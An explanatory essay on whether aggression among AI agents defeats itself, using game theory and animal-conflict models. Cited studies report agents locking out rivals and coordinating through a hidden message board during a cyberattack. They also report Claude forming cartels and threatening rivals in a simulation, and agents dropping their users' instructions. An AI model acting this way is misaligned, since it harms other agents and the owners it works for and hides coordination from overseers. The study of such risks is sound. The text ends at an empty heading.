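# Whether aggressive strategies among interacting AI agents undermine themselves

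## Background: agents, games and learning

AI agents increasingly share servers, codebases and markets with other AI agents. An agent can sometimes get further with its own task by damaging another agent, exploiting its cooperation, keeping it away from a resource or using the resource up first. These strategies can backfire when the victim retaliates, partners leave or the resource runs out, but they can also bring lasting benefits to the agent that uses them. Biologists in the 1970s asked much the same question about fighting animals and answered it with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

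Suppose two agents share a company's server. The accounts department's agent has orders to close the month's books, and the research department's agent has orders to finish a large simulation. The server is too small to run both jobs at full speed. Nobody told either agent to do harm, and neither gains from the other's failure in itself, but both hold administrator rights, so each can revoke the other's login and take the whole machine. The case is fictional, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which three agents had conflicting orders for one piece of software.

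### Games and equilibrium

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that interacts with an environment through observation and action, often in pursuit of a specified goal. A strategy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet, including after an attack. Researchers who train agents usually call this a policy. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the agent's own aims, whatever those are. These may differ from what the agent's owners want. The company would presumably like both jobs done, but each agent's payoff depends on only one of them.

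The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of a conflict like this one. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. On the server, cooperating means sharing the machine and defecting means locking the other agent out. The accounts agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Research agent shares | Research agent locks out |
|---|---|---|
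| **Accounts agent shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Accounts agent locks out** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are called the temptation to defect against a cooperator (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (S = 0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds the condition that R exceed the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With these payoffs, taking turns would earn each player an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

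Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, separate two motives for defecting, greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both. An agent gains 2 by locking the other out if it expects the other to share, and gains 1 if it expects to be locked out itself.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. We can find one by checking, for each cell of the table, whether either agent would gain by switching. If both share, either could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by locking the other out. If only one shares, it could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by locking the other out too. If both lock each other out, an agent that switched to sharing would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual lock-out is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents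 would prefer mutual sharing. An equilibrium is stable, but it is not necessarily good for anyone.

The result depends on the order of the payoffs. If a fight crashed the server, so that mutual lock-out had a lower payoff than giving way, the agents would be in the Hawk-Dove game, which has different equilibria. Much of the disagreement over whether aggression benefits an agent is about which of these games a given situation resembles.

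### Repeated play and the discount factor

Agents on the same server are likely to meet again, so the victim of an attack can retaliate later. Game theorists weight future payoffs by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. It is how much a payoff one step later counts compared with the same payoff now. It can represent impatience or the chance that there will be another round.

If δ = 0.9, two agents that share forever each earn 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If one instead locks the other out, and the victim responds with lock-outs in every later round, the attacker gets 5 once and then 1 a round. That is worth 5 + 9 = 14, less than half of what it would have earned by sharing. At δ = 0.2, attacking is worth more than sharing, 5.25 compared with 3.75. The two are equal at δ = 0.5. Above that value, sharing backed by the threat of permanent lock-out is a Nash equilibrium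 of the repeated game. Permanent mutual lock-out is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, so repetition makes sharing possible but does not guarantee it.

A programmer chooses the discount factor for an agent that learns by reward. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 per time step, which seems to make the agent very patient, but a step in a simulated world is short. If one round of a quarrel took a hundred steps, the next round would count for only 0.99^100, or about 0.37, as much. With the payoffs above, the threat of retaliation would then no longer be a sufficient deterrent.

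### Evolutionarily stable strategies

The Nash equilibrium is usually explained with players who understand the game and work out their best replies, but stability can also arise in populations. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. This concept came from the study of aggression. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought it into wide use in a 1973 paper on animal conflict, and Maynard Smith credited the idea to an unpublished manuscript by Price on the evolution of fighting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

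Write E(X, Y) for the payoff to an agent that plays X against an agent that plays Y. A strategy X is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy Y:

1. E(X, X) ≥ E(Y, X), and
2. if E(X, X) = E(Y, X), then E(X, Y) > E(Y, Y).

The two conditions come from comparing average payoffs when a small share ε of newcomers playing Y enters a large population playing X and agents meet at random. An incumbent earns (1 − ε)E(X, X) + εE(X, Y) on average, and a newcomer earns (1 − ε)E(Y, X) + εE(Y, Y). When ε is small, the first terms largely determine who earns more, because almost every opponent plays X. The rare meetings with newcomers matter only if the first terms are equal, and then incumbents must earn more in those meetings than newcomers do.

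The first condition alone means that X is a Nash equilibrium against itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of an equilibrium that fails the second condition. Two players earn 2 each if both choose the first option, and 1 each in every other case. If everyone chooses the second option, nobody gains by switching alone, so the population is at a Nash equilibrium. But a newcomer who chooses the first option loses nothing, and two such newcomers earn 2 each when they meet, so the first option can spread. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

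In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defection passes the test because a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while the defectors earn 1. Cooperation fails because a few defectors among cooperators earn more than the cooperators do. If 1 per cent of a population defects and the rest cooperate, defectors average 4.96 and cooperators 2.97. If each type then leaves copies in proportion to its payoff, defectors are a majority after nine rounds of copying, and eventually everyone defects. The average payoff falls by two thirds, from about 3 to 1, even though selection favours the strategy with the higher payoff at each step.

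This process does not require agents to understand the game, or even to know that they are in one, so the concept suits AI agents that people copy, select or retrain. The calculation describes a developer who deploys more copies of the versions that score well and drops the rest, or one who retrains a model on records of its successes. The payoff in the formula must then be whatever the developer selects for, which may be customer ratings or speed rather than the goal in the agent's instructions.

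### Agents that learn side by side

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained are typical. Each keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep discovering alternatives. After each step, it adds the reward it just received to the discounted estimate for the best action now available, then shifts the old estimate slightly toward that sum. Q(s, a) changes by α[r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where r is the reward, δ the discount factor, s′ the new situation, a′ any action available there, and α a small number that sets the speed of learning.

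The rule contains no term for a second agent. When two such agents learn in the same world, each treats the other as part of the environment, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls such an agent an independent learner. But the other agent is learning too. Suppose the accounts agent always locks the research agent out, while the research agent still shares in nine rounds out of ten. The accounts agent earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 a round. The research agent then learns that sharing brings it nothing and cuts back to one round in ten. The accounts agent's earnings drop to 1.4 a round, even though its own strategy has not changed. Switching to sharing would not recover the loss, since it would now earn only 0.3 a round.

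*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls this the moving target problem. Hostility is not its cause, since *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect among teammates. The problem removes the mathematical guarantee that a single learner would settle on a best strategy, although independent learning often works tolerably well in practice. Leibo and colleagues note that their agents do not reason about one another's learning. Such an agent cannot foresee that its attacks will teach the other to attack, and it experiences the result only later, when its environment has become less rewarding.

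### Language model agents

A language model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, through software tools or through moves in a game. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) contrasts the general knowledge that a language model brings from its training with policies that a system learns by repeated interaction with one environment. Unlike the agents above, a language model therefore has dispositions before its first game. During play, its internal parameters often stay fixed, and only the text it receives changes. In the experiments of *When Agents Lie* (2026), for instance, each agent rated the others' trustworthiness after a round, and the researchers pasted those ratings into its instructions for the next one. An agent's distrust of another can therefore affect how it plays later rounds without any learning in the earlier sense.

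The dispositions vary widely between models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap is probably real, but its exact size means little because the two models faced different sets of opponents. Behaviour in the last round, when no one can retaliate, is perhaps more informative. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round nine but never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten.

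Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, found a similar spread in a public goods game. Five copies of one model each received 20 tokens a round and could pay any number into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so each token paid in returned only 0.32 to the payer. With no messages and no punishment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents paid something in every round, Grok 3 agents in 16 per cent of cases and Qwen Plus agents never. These rates count any payment, however small, and the Claude agents kept half their tokens. The rates also varied between experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96 per cent of the time in this experiment but 55.5 per cent in the silent condition of the next one, which nominally had the same set-up.

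The evolutionary picture, in which a new strategy starts out rare, also fits AI agents less well because their dispositions come with the model. Copies of one model tend to act alike. Anthropic reports that 18 of 30 agents on the same model independently gave a new branch of code the same name, and that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma such agents all defected at the same moment, which left all of them worse off. When a company replaces one model with another, every agent it runs may change strategy at once. Affonso measured 50.3 per cent cooperation for GPT-4o Mini and 6.3 per cent for its successor GPT-5 Mini. A strategy that can withstand a few newcomers may not withstand a change on that scale.

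The distinction between the two kinds of agent is not fixed. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train teams of language models together instead of relying on clever prompts. To the extent that they do, the moving target problem also applies to language models.

### Common-pool resources

A common-pool resource is hard to keep others from using and shrinks as it is used. A fishery is the textbook case. The server's memory is another, because any agent with a login can claim some, and what one agent claims the other cannot have. In the public goods game, an agent free-rides by giving too little to the fund. With a common pool, it free-rides by taking too much, and it can ruin the resource for everyone without attacking anybody. How hard it is to keep others out is a matter of degree, and aggression can change it. An agent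 that revokes its rival's login turns the common pool into private property, and may then have a reason to conserve the memory instead of grabbing it.

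## What counts as aggression and what counts as self-defeat

The accounts agent can deprive the research agent of memory by revoking that agent's login or by starting so many processes of its own that no memory remains. Ecologists make a similar distinction among animals. *Physical evidence of direct antagonistic interactions between trematodes in the host gut*, which describes parasitic flatworms attacking their own kind, distinguishes interference competition from exploitative competition. Interference competition means actively keeping others from a resource, usually by aggression, while exploitative competition means leaving less for others simply by consuming it.

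### Aggression and what resembles it

Aggression among AI agents can likewise be defined as an act that advances one agent by damaging, disabling, threatening or removing another. Damage means the loss of something the victim needs to act, such as its login, files or running processes, so a lower score alone does not count. A threat counts because it works through the prospect of such damage.

Under this definition, an act is aggression if the agent would not have benefited from it had the other agent's powers stayed intact. The lock-out is aggression because the accounts agent would have gained nothing if the research agent could still log in after the revocation. Filling the memory is not aggression, since it brings the same benefit when the research agent is idle.

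Over-use means taking more from a shared resource than it can replace, without attacking anyone. It can do more harm than many attacks. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mentions that AI crawlers, which download web pages as training data, accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline with their traffic. The crashes cut off the crawlers' own supply of data. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents competing for places in a job queue flooded it with programs that polled it 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs.

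This definition does not mention intent, which is central to the usual definitions of human aggression. According to *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior*, intent distinguishes aggression from accidents and from a surgeon's cut. That test is hard to apply to a program whose only motivation is a set of reward estimates. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use words such as "competing" and "colluding" for patterns of behaviour and their effects, without assuming human-like intent, and "aggression" can be used the same way. The closest human counterpart is what *Maladaptive Aggression* calls instrumental aggression, where harm is a means to some reward. An agent rewarded for finishing ahead of its rivals also fits the definition if it gets ahead by disabling them.

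A price cut shows why damage has to mean more than a lower score. Suppose two agents sell the same article for 10, and each pays 6 to supply it. One cuts its price to 9 and takes most of the customers. The rival may lose more money than a minor act of sabotage would have cost it, but this is still hard competition, because the rival keeps its stock and can respond by charging 8. If the first agent instead drops its price to 4, it loses 2 on every sale and can recover the money only if the rival closes down, so this cut counts as aggression. An observer who sees the prices but not the costs may be unable to tell the two kinds of price cut apart.

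A pre-emptive lock-out is harder to classify. Suppose the accounts agent revokes the research agent's login because it expects the research agent to do the same to it. Its motive is to protect itself, but it still gains by disabling the other agent. Defence stops an attack that has begun and leaves the defender with no more than it had before, as when an agent kills a process that is deleting its files. The lock-out is not defence, because no attack has begun and the accounts agent ends up with the whole machine.

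Very few lock-outs would count as aggression if expecting an attack were enough to make them defensive. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, when they were following orders of their own. Psychologists call a similar error in people hostile attribution bias, and *Maladaptive Aggression* links it to reactive aggression.

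Punishment also harms another agent, but in response to a breach of a rule. Suppose a rule allows each of five agents 20 units of memory, and one takes 40. Another agent cuts the over-user back to 10 for an hour. The punisher gains only its share of a better-kept resource if the 30 units return to the common pool, but if it keeps them for itself, it is using the rule as a pretext for aggression. It also matters whether the rule applies to the punisher and whether the sanction ends when the over-use does. The boundary is not sharp, because an agent that writes the rules can write them to suit itself. Agents can also use the same tools for aggression and defence. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that an agent can use a binding commitment either to make a threat or to protect itself against one.

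### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

Research on multi-agent risk uses the word "conflict" more often than "aggression", and the two are not the same thing. Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by how far the agents' goals agree and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two cars give way to opposite sides |
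| Conflict | Different, with some overlap | Yes | Two agents lock each other out |
| Collusion | Usually different, with some overlap | No | Sellers agree on a minimum price |

The first row comes from their own experiment. They trained one model on American rules, which require drivers to move right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, which require them to move left. Together, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither model gained anything at the other's expense.

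Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, among agents whose goals partly differ. An outcome is on the frontier if no alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual lock-out counts as conflict because it gives each agent 1, while mutual sharing would give each 3. The definition also covers over-use, such as when boats exhaust a fishery without attacking one another.

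In another respect, conflict is narrower than aggression. If only the accounts agent locks the other out, the payoffs are 5 and 0, and every alternative in the table would give the accounts agent less. A successful one-sided attack is therefore on the frontier, and not a conflict by the formal definition, unless the agents can pay each other. Hammond and colleagues still list coercion and extortion as conflicts, so they seem to use the word more loosely in practice. Measuring only wasted payoffs would miss the most successful attacks.

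They also list seven conditions that can cause these failures: private information, the structure of the network connecting the agents, selection for undesirable behaviour, feedback between agents that adapt to one another, a lack of trust or of credible commitments, goals or capabilities that arise only in groups, and weak security. Selection and trust are most directly relevant to self-defeat, because they affect whether an aggressor's behaviour ever leaves it worse off.

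Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, but they think conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls miscoordination a "proper failure", which shared communication standards can reduce, and attributes conflict and collusion to agents that successfully maximise their own utility. It concludes that, under certain conditions, such agents will inevitably drift toward harmful behaviour whatever their safety training. This conclusion is probably too strong for language model agents, whose behaviour does not follow from a fixed utility function. In Anthropic's experiment, models with the same conflicting orders differed widely in how often they reached a truce.

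Attempts to prevent one of these failures can encourage another. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses a cyberattack on Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through a hidden message board. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents helped to make them defer to one another. Training agents to stand up for themselves, however, risks making them aggressive. After Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist adversarial agents, Claude formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated contest between vending businesses. The training seems to have caused this behaviour, which disappeared when Anthropic left the training out for Opus 4.8.

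### Ways in which a strategy can defeat itself

An aggressive strategy can fail the agent that uses it, the group, or the person the agent works for, and these failures do not always occur together. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supplied much of the vocabulary for describing them. It calls a theory about how to act "directly individually self-defeating" when anyone who successfully follows it will certainly achieve the aims it gives them less well than if they had not done so. A theory is "directly collectively self-defeating" when, if everyone successfully follows it, each person will certainly achieve those aims less well than if nobody had.

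Parfit's main example was the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person the aim that his own life go as well as possible. This theory cannot be directly individually self-defeating, because following it successfully means doing whatever is in fact best for oneself, but it can be collectively self-defeating, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

#### Failure for the individual

A strategy such as "lock out every agent you meet" is cruder than a theory that says "do whatever is best for you", so an agent can carry it out perfectly and still end up worse off. A strategy is individually self-defeating if an agent using it would better achieve its own aims by switching to another available strategy while the other agents kept theirs. Suppose the research agent responds to a lock-out by deleting files worth 6 to the accounts agent. Locking out the research agent then gives the accounts agent 5 − 6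 = −1, whereas sharing would have given it 3.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) offers a possible case of self-defeating aggression among language model agents. The researchers told some agents to value their own survival and reproduction, without telling them to attack their own type. At step 2, one of them decided that another agent of its type was its most dangerous competitor and struck it, reducing its health from 20 points to 14. The attacks continued for several rounds. At step 15, a coalition of agents with moral instructions eliminated the attacker, which by then had no allies. Peace might not have saved the attacker, since the coalition also ignored its victim, which never hit back and tried to arrange joint hunts with them.

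An agent can also lose through its reputation, without choosing the wrong act. Parfit imagines a driver stranded in a desert who offers a stranger a reward for a lift home. The driver cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once home, he would have no reason to pay. The stranger can see this and leaves him there. Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory "indirectly" self-defeating in such cases because the harm comes from the driver's disposition rather than any particular act. Parfit does not think the theory fails in its own terms, because under it the driver should become trustworthy if he could. An AI agent could be in the driver's position if others can look up how its model behaves. Cooperation rates like those Affonso measured would be enough to make some partners stay away.

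#### Failure for the group

Suppose ten agents share a server, and each can run a script that pauses the others' jobs. Running it raises an agent's own payoff by 3 and lowers each other agent's payoff by 1. An agent is therefore 3 better off running the script, whatever the others do. But if all ten run it, each ends up with 3 − 9 = −6, compared with 0 if none do. The script is collectively self-defeating because it serves each agent best but leaves all of them worse off when all use it. It is not individually self-defeating, and no strategy can be both in the same situation.

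The agents will not necessarily stop if they notice their loss, because an agent that drops its script while the other nine keep theirs falls from −6 to −9. Parfit similarly argues that a collective loss does not make the Self-interest Theory fail in its own terms, because the theory concerns each person's success, not the group's.

Parfit adds that the dilemma is genuine only if one party's choice does not affect what the others do. Two parties who meet repeatedly seldom satisfy this condition, because either can later reward or punish the other. In a very large group, however, one member's choice hardly affects what most of the others do. Retaliation should therefore deter an AI agent more easily when the agent has one regular partner than when it is one of thousands on a public network.

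#### Success that depends on rarity

Some strategies are advantageous only while few agents use them. Suppose an agent still gets 5 for attacking a sharer, 3 for mutual sharing and 0 for sharing with an attacker, but two attackers who meet wreck each other's work and lose 4 each. If one agent in ten attacks and agents meet at random, attackers average 4.1 and sharers 2.7. If half attack, attackers average 0.5 and sharers 1.5.

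The two strategies do equally well when a third of the agents attack. Above that share, an attacker would gain by switching, so attacking is individually self-defeating. Below it, the number of attackers tends to grow. Aggression therefore limits itself but does not disappear, and it still leaves the group worse off. Everyone averages 2 at the balance point, compared with 3 in a population without attackers.

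#### Success that does not last

Suppose an attack gains an agent 4 immediately but loses it 1 in each of the next ten rounds because other agents stop sharing data with it. Without discounting, the attacker loses 6 overall. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the later losses at about 5.9 and would do better not to attack. An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 values them at about 2.3, so by its own measure the attack succeeds.

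Parfit describes a similar pattern in the Present-aim Theory, which tells people to do what best achieves the aims they have now. He uses his own untidiness as an example. At each moment he does best by wasting no energy on tidying, but as a result he achieves less at every later moment. Someone who reviews the whole period may call this self-defeating, although each choice was right by the aims he had at the time. A developer who trains an agent to care about the next few minutes, then judges it by its results over a year, may also call its behavior self-defeating.

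#### Success for the agent and failure for its user

An agent's payoff may also differ from what the people it works for want. Suppose the company that owns the accounts and research agents' server values each finished job at 6. If the agents share, both jobs finish and the company gets 12. If the accounts agent successfully locks out the research agent, its own payoff rises from 3 to 5, but only one job finishes and the company gets 6.

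Agents can also fail their users when they settle a conflict peacefully. In several of Anthropic's runs, agents told to rewrite the same program in different languages settled the conflict with a performance contest. The Rust agent looked for measures that appeared neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although nobody had asked the users whether they agreed to the contest.

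The same strategy can be self-defeating or not depending on who owns the agents. If one company owns all ten agents in the script example, it loses 9 and gains 3 from each script, so it has good reason to forbid them. If ten companies own one agent each, every owner gains from its own agent's script and can do little about the other nine. Reid and colleagues distinguish singular governance, where one organisation controls every agent, from federated governance, where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and from open environments with no central authority. One organisation can stop all ten scripts only under singular governance. Training each agent to serve its own user faithfully would not solve the problem in the other two settings because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, such agents can still come into conflict when their users' interests diverge.

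### The argument that aggression undermines itself

Many people expect aggression to be a losing strategy in the long run. Stated in full, the general argument for this is:

1. Aggression has costs.
2. Enough of these costs return to the aggressor.
3. They return before the aggressor has won or left.
4. The process that shapes the aggressor's behaviour registers them.
5. Therefore, aggressive strategies decline.

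How much cost must fall on the aggressor to make an attack self-defeating depends on the gain and the delay. Let g be what an attack gains compared with the best peaceful alternative, c the total cost it causes, q the share of that cost that falls on the aggressor, and t the number of rounds before it does. With a discount factor δ per round, the attack is a mistake for the aggressor if q × c × δ^t > g. Suppose g = 4, c = 10, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. If the aggressor's share of the cost arrives after two rounds, it counts as 4.05 and the attack does not pay. One more round of delay reduces the same cost to about 3.6, so the attack does pay.

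Each premise is open to doubt. Aggression may involve little risk or effort for the aggressor. A fighting animal risks injury, but an agent with administrator rights can revoke a login with a single command.

Even a very destructive attack may do the aggressor little harm, because the damage can fall on the victim, other agents or the server's owners. In the script example, each script does damage worth 9, none of it to the agent that runs it.

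Timing is another difficulty. A decisive attack may disable the only agent that could have retaliated, and an agent that shuts down after finishing its task never faces consequences that come later.

Training may count an attack's gains but not the losses it causes. Anderson warns that competitive training could reward exploitation, and that scoring agents by their apparent contribution to a group could reward them for taking credit from others.

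The loss of an individual aggressor does not establish that its strategy undermines itself. When the coalition in *Why Are We Moral?* eliminated the agent that had attacked its own kind, this did not by itself change the model or the instructions that had led to the attack. If the researchers started another run with both unchanged, they could expect the same disposition to appear again. The strategy would decline only if someone retrained the model, rewrote the instructions or stopped using that kind of agent, or if the agents themselves learned from what happened.

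## Fighting over a prize

How much the harm from fighting restrains aggression depends on how large that harm is relative to the prize. The simplest model of this is the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk attacks and fights until one side is injured. A dove makes a show of strength but leaves as soon as its opponent attacks. The loser of a fight suffers harm C. All hawks are equally strong, so when two hawks meet, each averages (V − C)/2. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove leaves unharmed with 0. Two doves average V/2 each.

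Two AI agents are in much the same position when both want the same hour on a processor and a fight would corrupt the loser's files. If the hour is worth 4 and the files 10, an agent's payoffs are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

### Costly fights and cheap fights

A lone hawk among doves earns 4 a meeting while the doves earn 2, so hawks spread. A lone dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks lose 3, so doves spread too. If p is the share of hawks, hawks average −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p and doves average 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. These averages are equal at p = 0.4, or V/C in general. Everyone then averages 1.2, less than the 2 they would average if all were doves.

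The replicator equation describes how a population moves toward this balance:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(H − D)

H and D are the average payoffs of hawks and doves. The share of hawks, p, grows while hawks earn more than doves and shrinks while they earn less, and it changes faster when the gap is wide. The factor p(1 − p) slows the change when either type is rare, because there are few hawks to copy or few doves to replace. Here H − D = 2 − 5p, which is positive when p is below 40 per cent and negative when it is above.

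Maynard Smith (1974) points out in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that the balance can take two forms. Either 40 per cent of the animals always fight, or every animal fights at random in 40 per cent of its contests. With AI agents, the first form would be a mixture of models and the second a single model that behaves unpredictably. The random strategy passes the test for evolutionary stability by the second condition. Every strategy earns 1.2 against a population that plays it, so its stability depends on how it does against newcomers. Against a newcomer that fights with probability q, the random strategy earns 5(0.4 − q)² more than the newcomer earns against its own kind, which is positive for every q other than 0.4. John Haigh proved in an appendix to Maynard Smith's paper that, trivial cases aside, every game of this kind with two strategies has a stable strategy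 or mixture. A game with three strategies may have neither, and a simulated population playing one such game moved in cycles.

At equilibrium, a hawk would gain nothing by becoming a dove, so attacking is not self-defeating for the individual. But the group loses an average of 0.8 per agent per contest, because two hawks meet in 16 per cent of contests and each of those contests destroys 10.

The result changes when losing a fight does less harm. If it reduces an agent's payoff by 3 instead of 10, two hawks average (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 each. A hawk now does better than a dove against both hawks (0.5 compared with 0) and doves (4 compared with 2). A population of hawks is therefore evolutionarily stable, although its members average 0.5 each and would average 2 if they were all doves. The payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and attacking is collectively self-defeating.

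Making fights less harmful can therefore make everyone worse off. Suppose an operator installs backups that halve the damage from losing a fight, from 10 to 5. The stable share of hawks doubles to 80 per cent, and the average payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.4. As the damage shrinks further, the average payoff keeps falling until it reaches zero, when the damage equals the value of the prize, and then rises again. If losing did 20 in damage instead, 20 per cent would be hawks and the average payoff would be 1.6.

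### Why animals hold back

The game with V and C simplifies an earlier model. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals so seldom use their most dangerous weapons on their own kind. Males of many snake species wrestle without biting, and mule deer bucks do not attack a rival that turns and exposes its side. Biologists usually explained this restraint by its benefit to the species. Maynard Smith and Price used a computer simulation to test whether it could benefit the individual.

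In their simulation, two animals took turns to make a conventional move, make a dangerous move or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and an injured animal always retreated. Winning was worth 60, a serious injury cost 100, a scratch cost 2, and an uninjured animal could earn up to 20 for the time that a short contest saved. The animals had no memory of earlier contests. They followed one of five strategies:

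- Hawk always makes dangerous moves.
- Mouse never does, and flees at the first one it receives.
- Bully attacks an opponent that does not fight back, but backs down from one that does.
- Retaliator fights conventionally unless its opponent attacks, and then strikes back.
- Prober-Retaliator does the same, but occasionally attacks unprovoked and keeps attacking if it meets no resistance.

Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. The payoffs below are averages for a rare newcomer in a population of Hawks and in a population of Retaliators.

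| Newcomer | Among Hawks | Among Retaliators |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 26.9 |

Hawks do badly against other Hawks, and Mouse and Bully can both displace them. In a population of Retaliators, no strategy scores higher than Retaliator, and a Hawk loses 18.1 per contest because its opponent strikes back within the same fight.

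Maynard Smith and Price call Retaliator evolutionarily stable, but it narrowly fails the two-condition test. Mice and Retaliators never fight each other and all earn 29.0, so Mice can become more common by chance. Once Mice exceed 7 per cent of the population, Prober-Retaliators become the most common type, because their occasional attacks succeed against Mice. Developers who train agents never to fight back may likewise give an advantage to agents that test which others they can push aside.

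According to Maynard Smith and Price, either of two large changes would make Hawk the stable strategy. The first is to raise the chance of injury from a dangerous move from 10 to 90 per cent, which favours whoever strikes first. This must assume that the blow can land before a Mouse escapes, because under the original rules a Mouse always gets away unhurt and would still score about 20 against a Hawk, while Hawks would lose points by fighting each other. The second is to make retreat as damaging as injury, as in a species whose members fight only once in their lives and depend on that fight for all their offspring.

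Both changes could describe AI agents that can lock each other out with a single command, or that exist only to finish one task.

### Strength and bluff

Hawks in these models are equally strong, but real rivals seldom are. If an agent has probability w of beating a hawk, its average payoff from fighting is 4w − 10(1 − w) = 14w − 10. It gets 0 by leaving, so fighting is better only if its chance of winning exceeds about 71 per cent.

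Suppose both agents can see which is stronger, and the stronger one wins 80 per cent of fights. It earns 1.2 on average by fighting a hawk and 4 by attacking a dove, so it attacks either way. The weaker agent would lose 7.2 on average by fighting back, so it leaves, and the stronger agent takes the whole prize without a fight. If each agent is the stronger one in half its meetings, both average 2, as they would among doves. But an agent that is always stronger takes every prize without fighting, because the threat of a fight is enough. Its aggression is stable and profitable, and an observer who counted only fights would not notice it.

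Some animals display their strength before they fight. When two funnel-web spiders contest a web, they vibrate it, which reveals their weight, and the lighter one retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to a likely loser's back can make it win.

A smaller advantage has a less predictable effect. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, even the stronger agent would lose 1.6 on average by fighting a determined opponent. If it expects the weaker agent to attack, it does better to leave, so there is an equilibrium in which the weaker agent always takes the prize.

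If neither agent knows who is stronger, each can only assume an even chance of winning, and the stable share of hawks is again 40 per cent. Agents do much better if each knows its own strength, even without knowing its rival's. If the stronger agent always wins, only the strongest sixth of the population should be willing to fight. An agent at the cut-off loses 10 against each rival that is willing to fight and gains an extra 2 against each that is not, and these balance when one rival in six is willing. Both agents are then willing, and so fight, in 1 meeting in 36, and the average payoff is 1.86.

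Agents have reason to exaggerate, however. Maynard Smith and Price observe that the best reply to a Hawk in their simulation was to leave immediately, so an animal can benefit from appearing reckless. They suggest this explains why some threat displays look like uncontrollable rage. If most of the rage is pretence, selection favours animals that don't retreat from it, and only a sign that is hard to fake still deters opponents. Their example is the male elephant in musth, a period of heightened aggression during which a dark fluid runs down its face and other elephants avoid it. For an AI agent, a public record of how its model has behaved could perhaps serve as a similar sign.

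### Ownership

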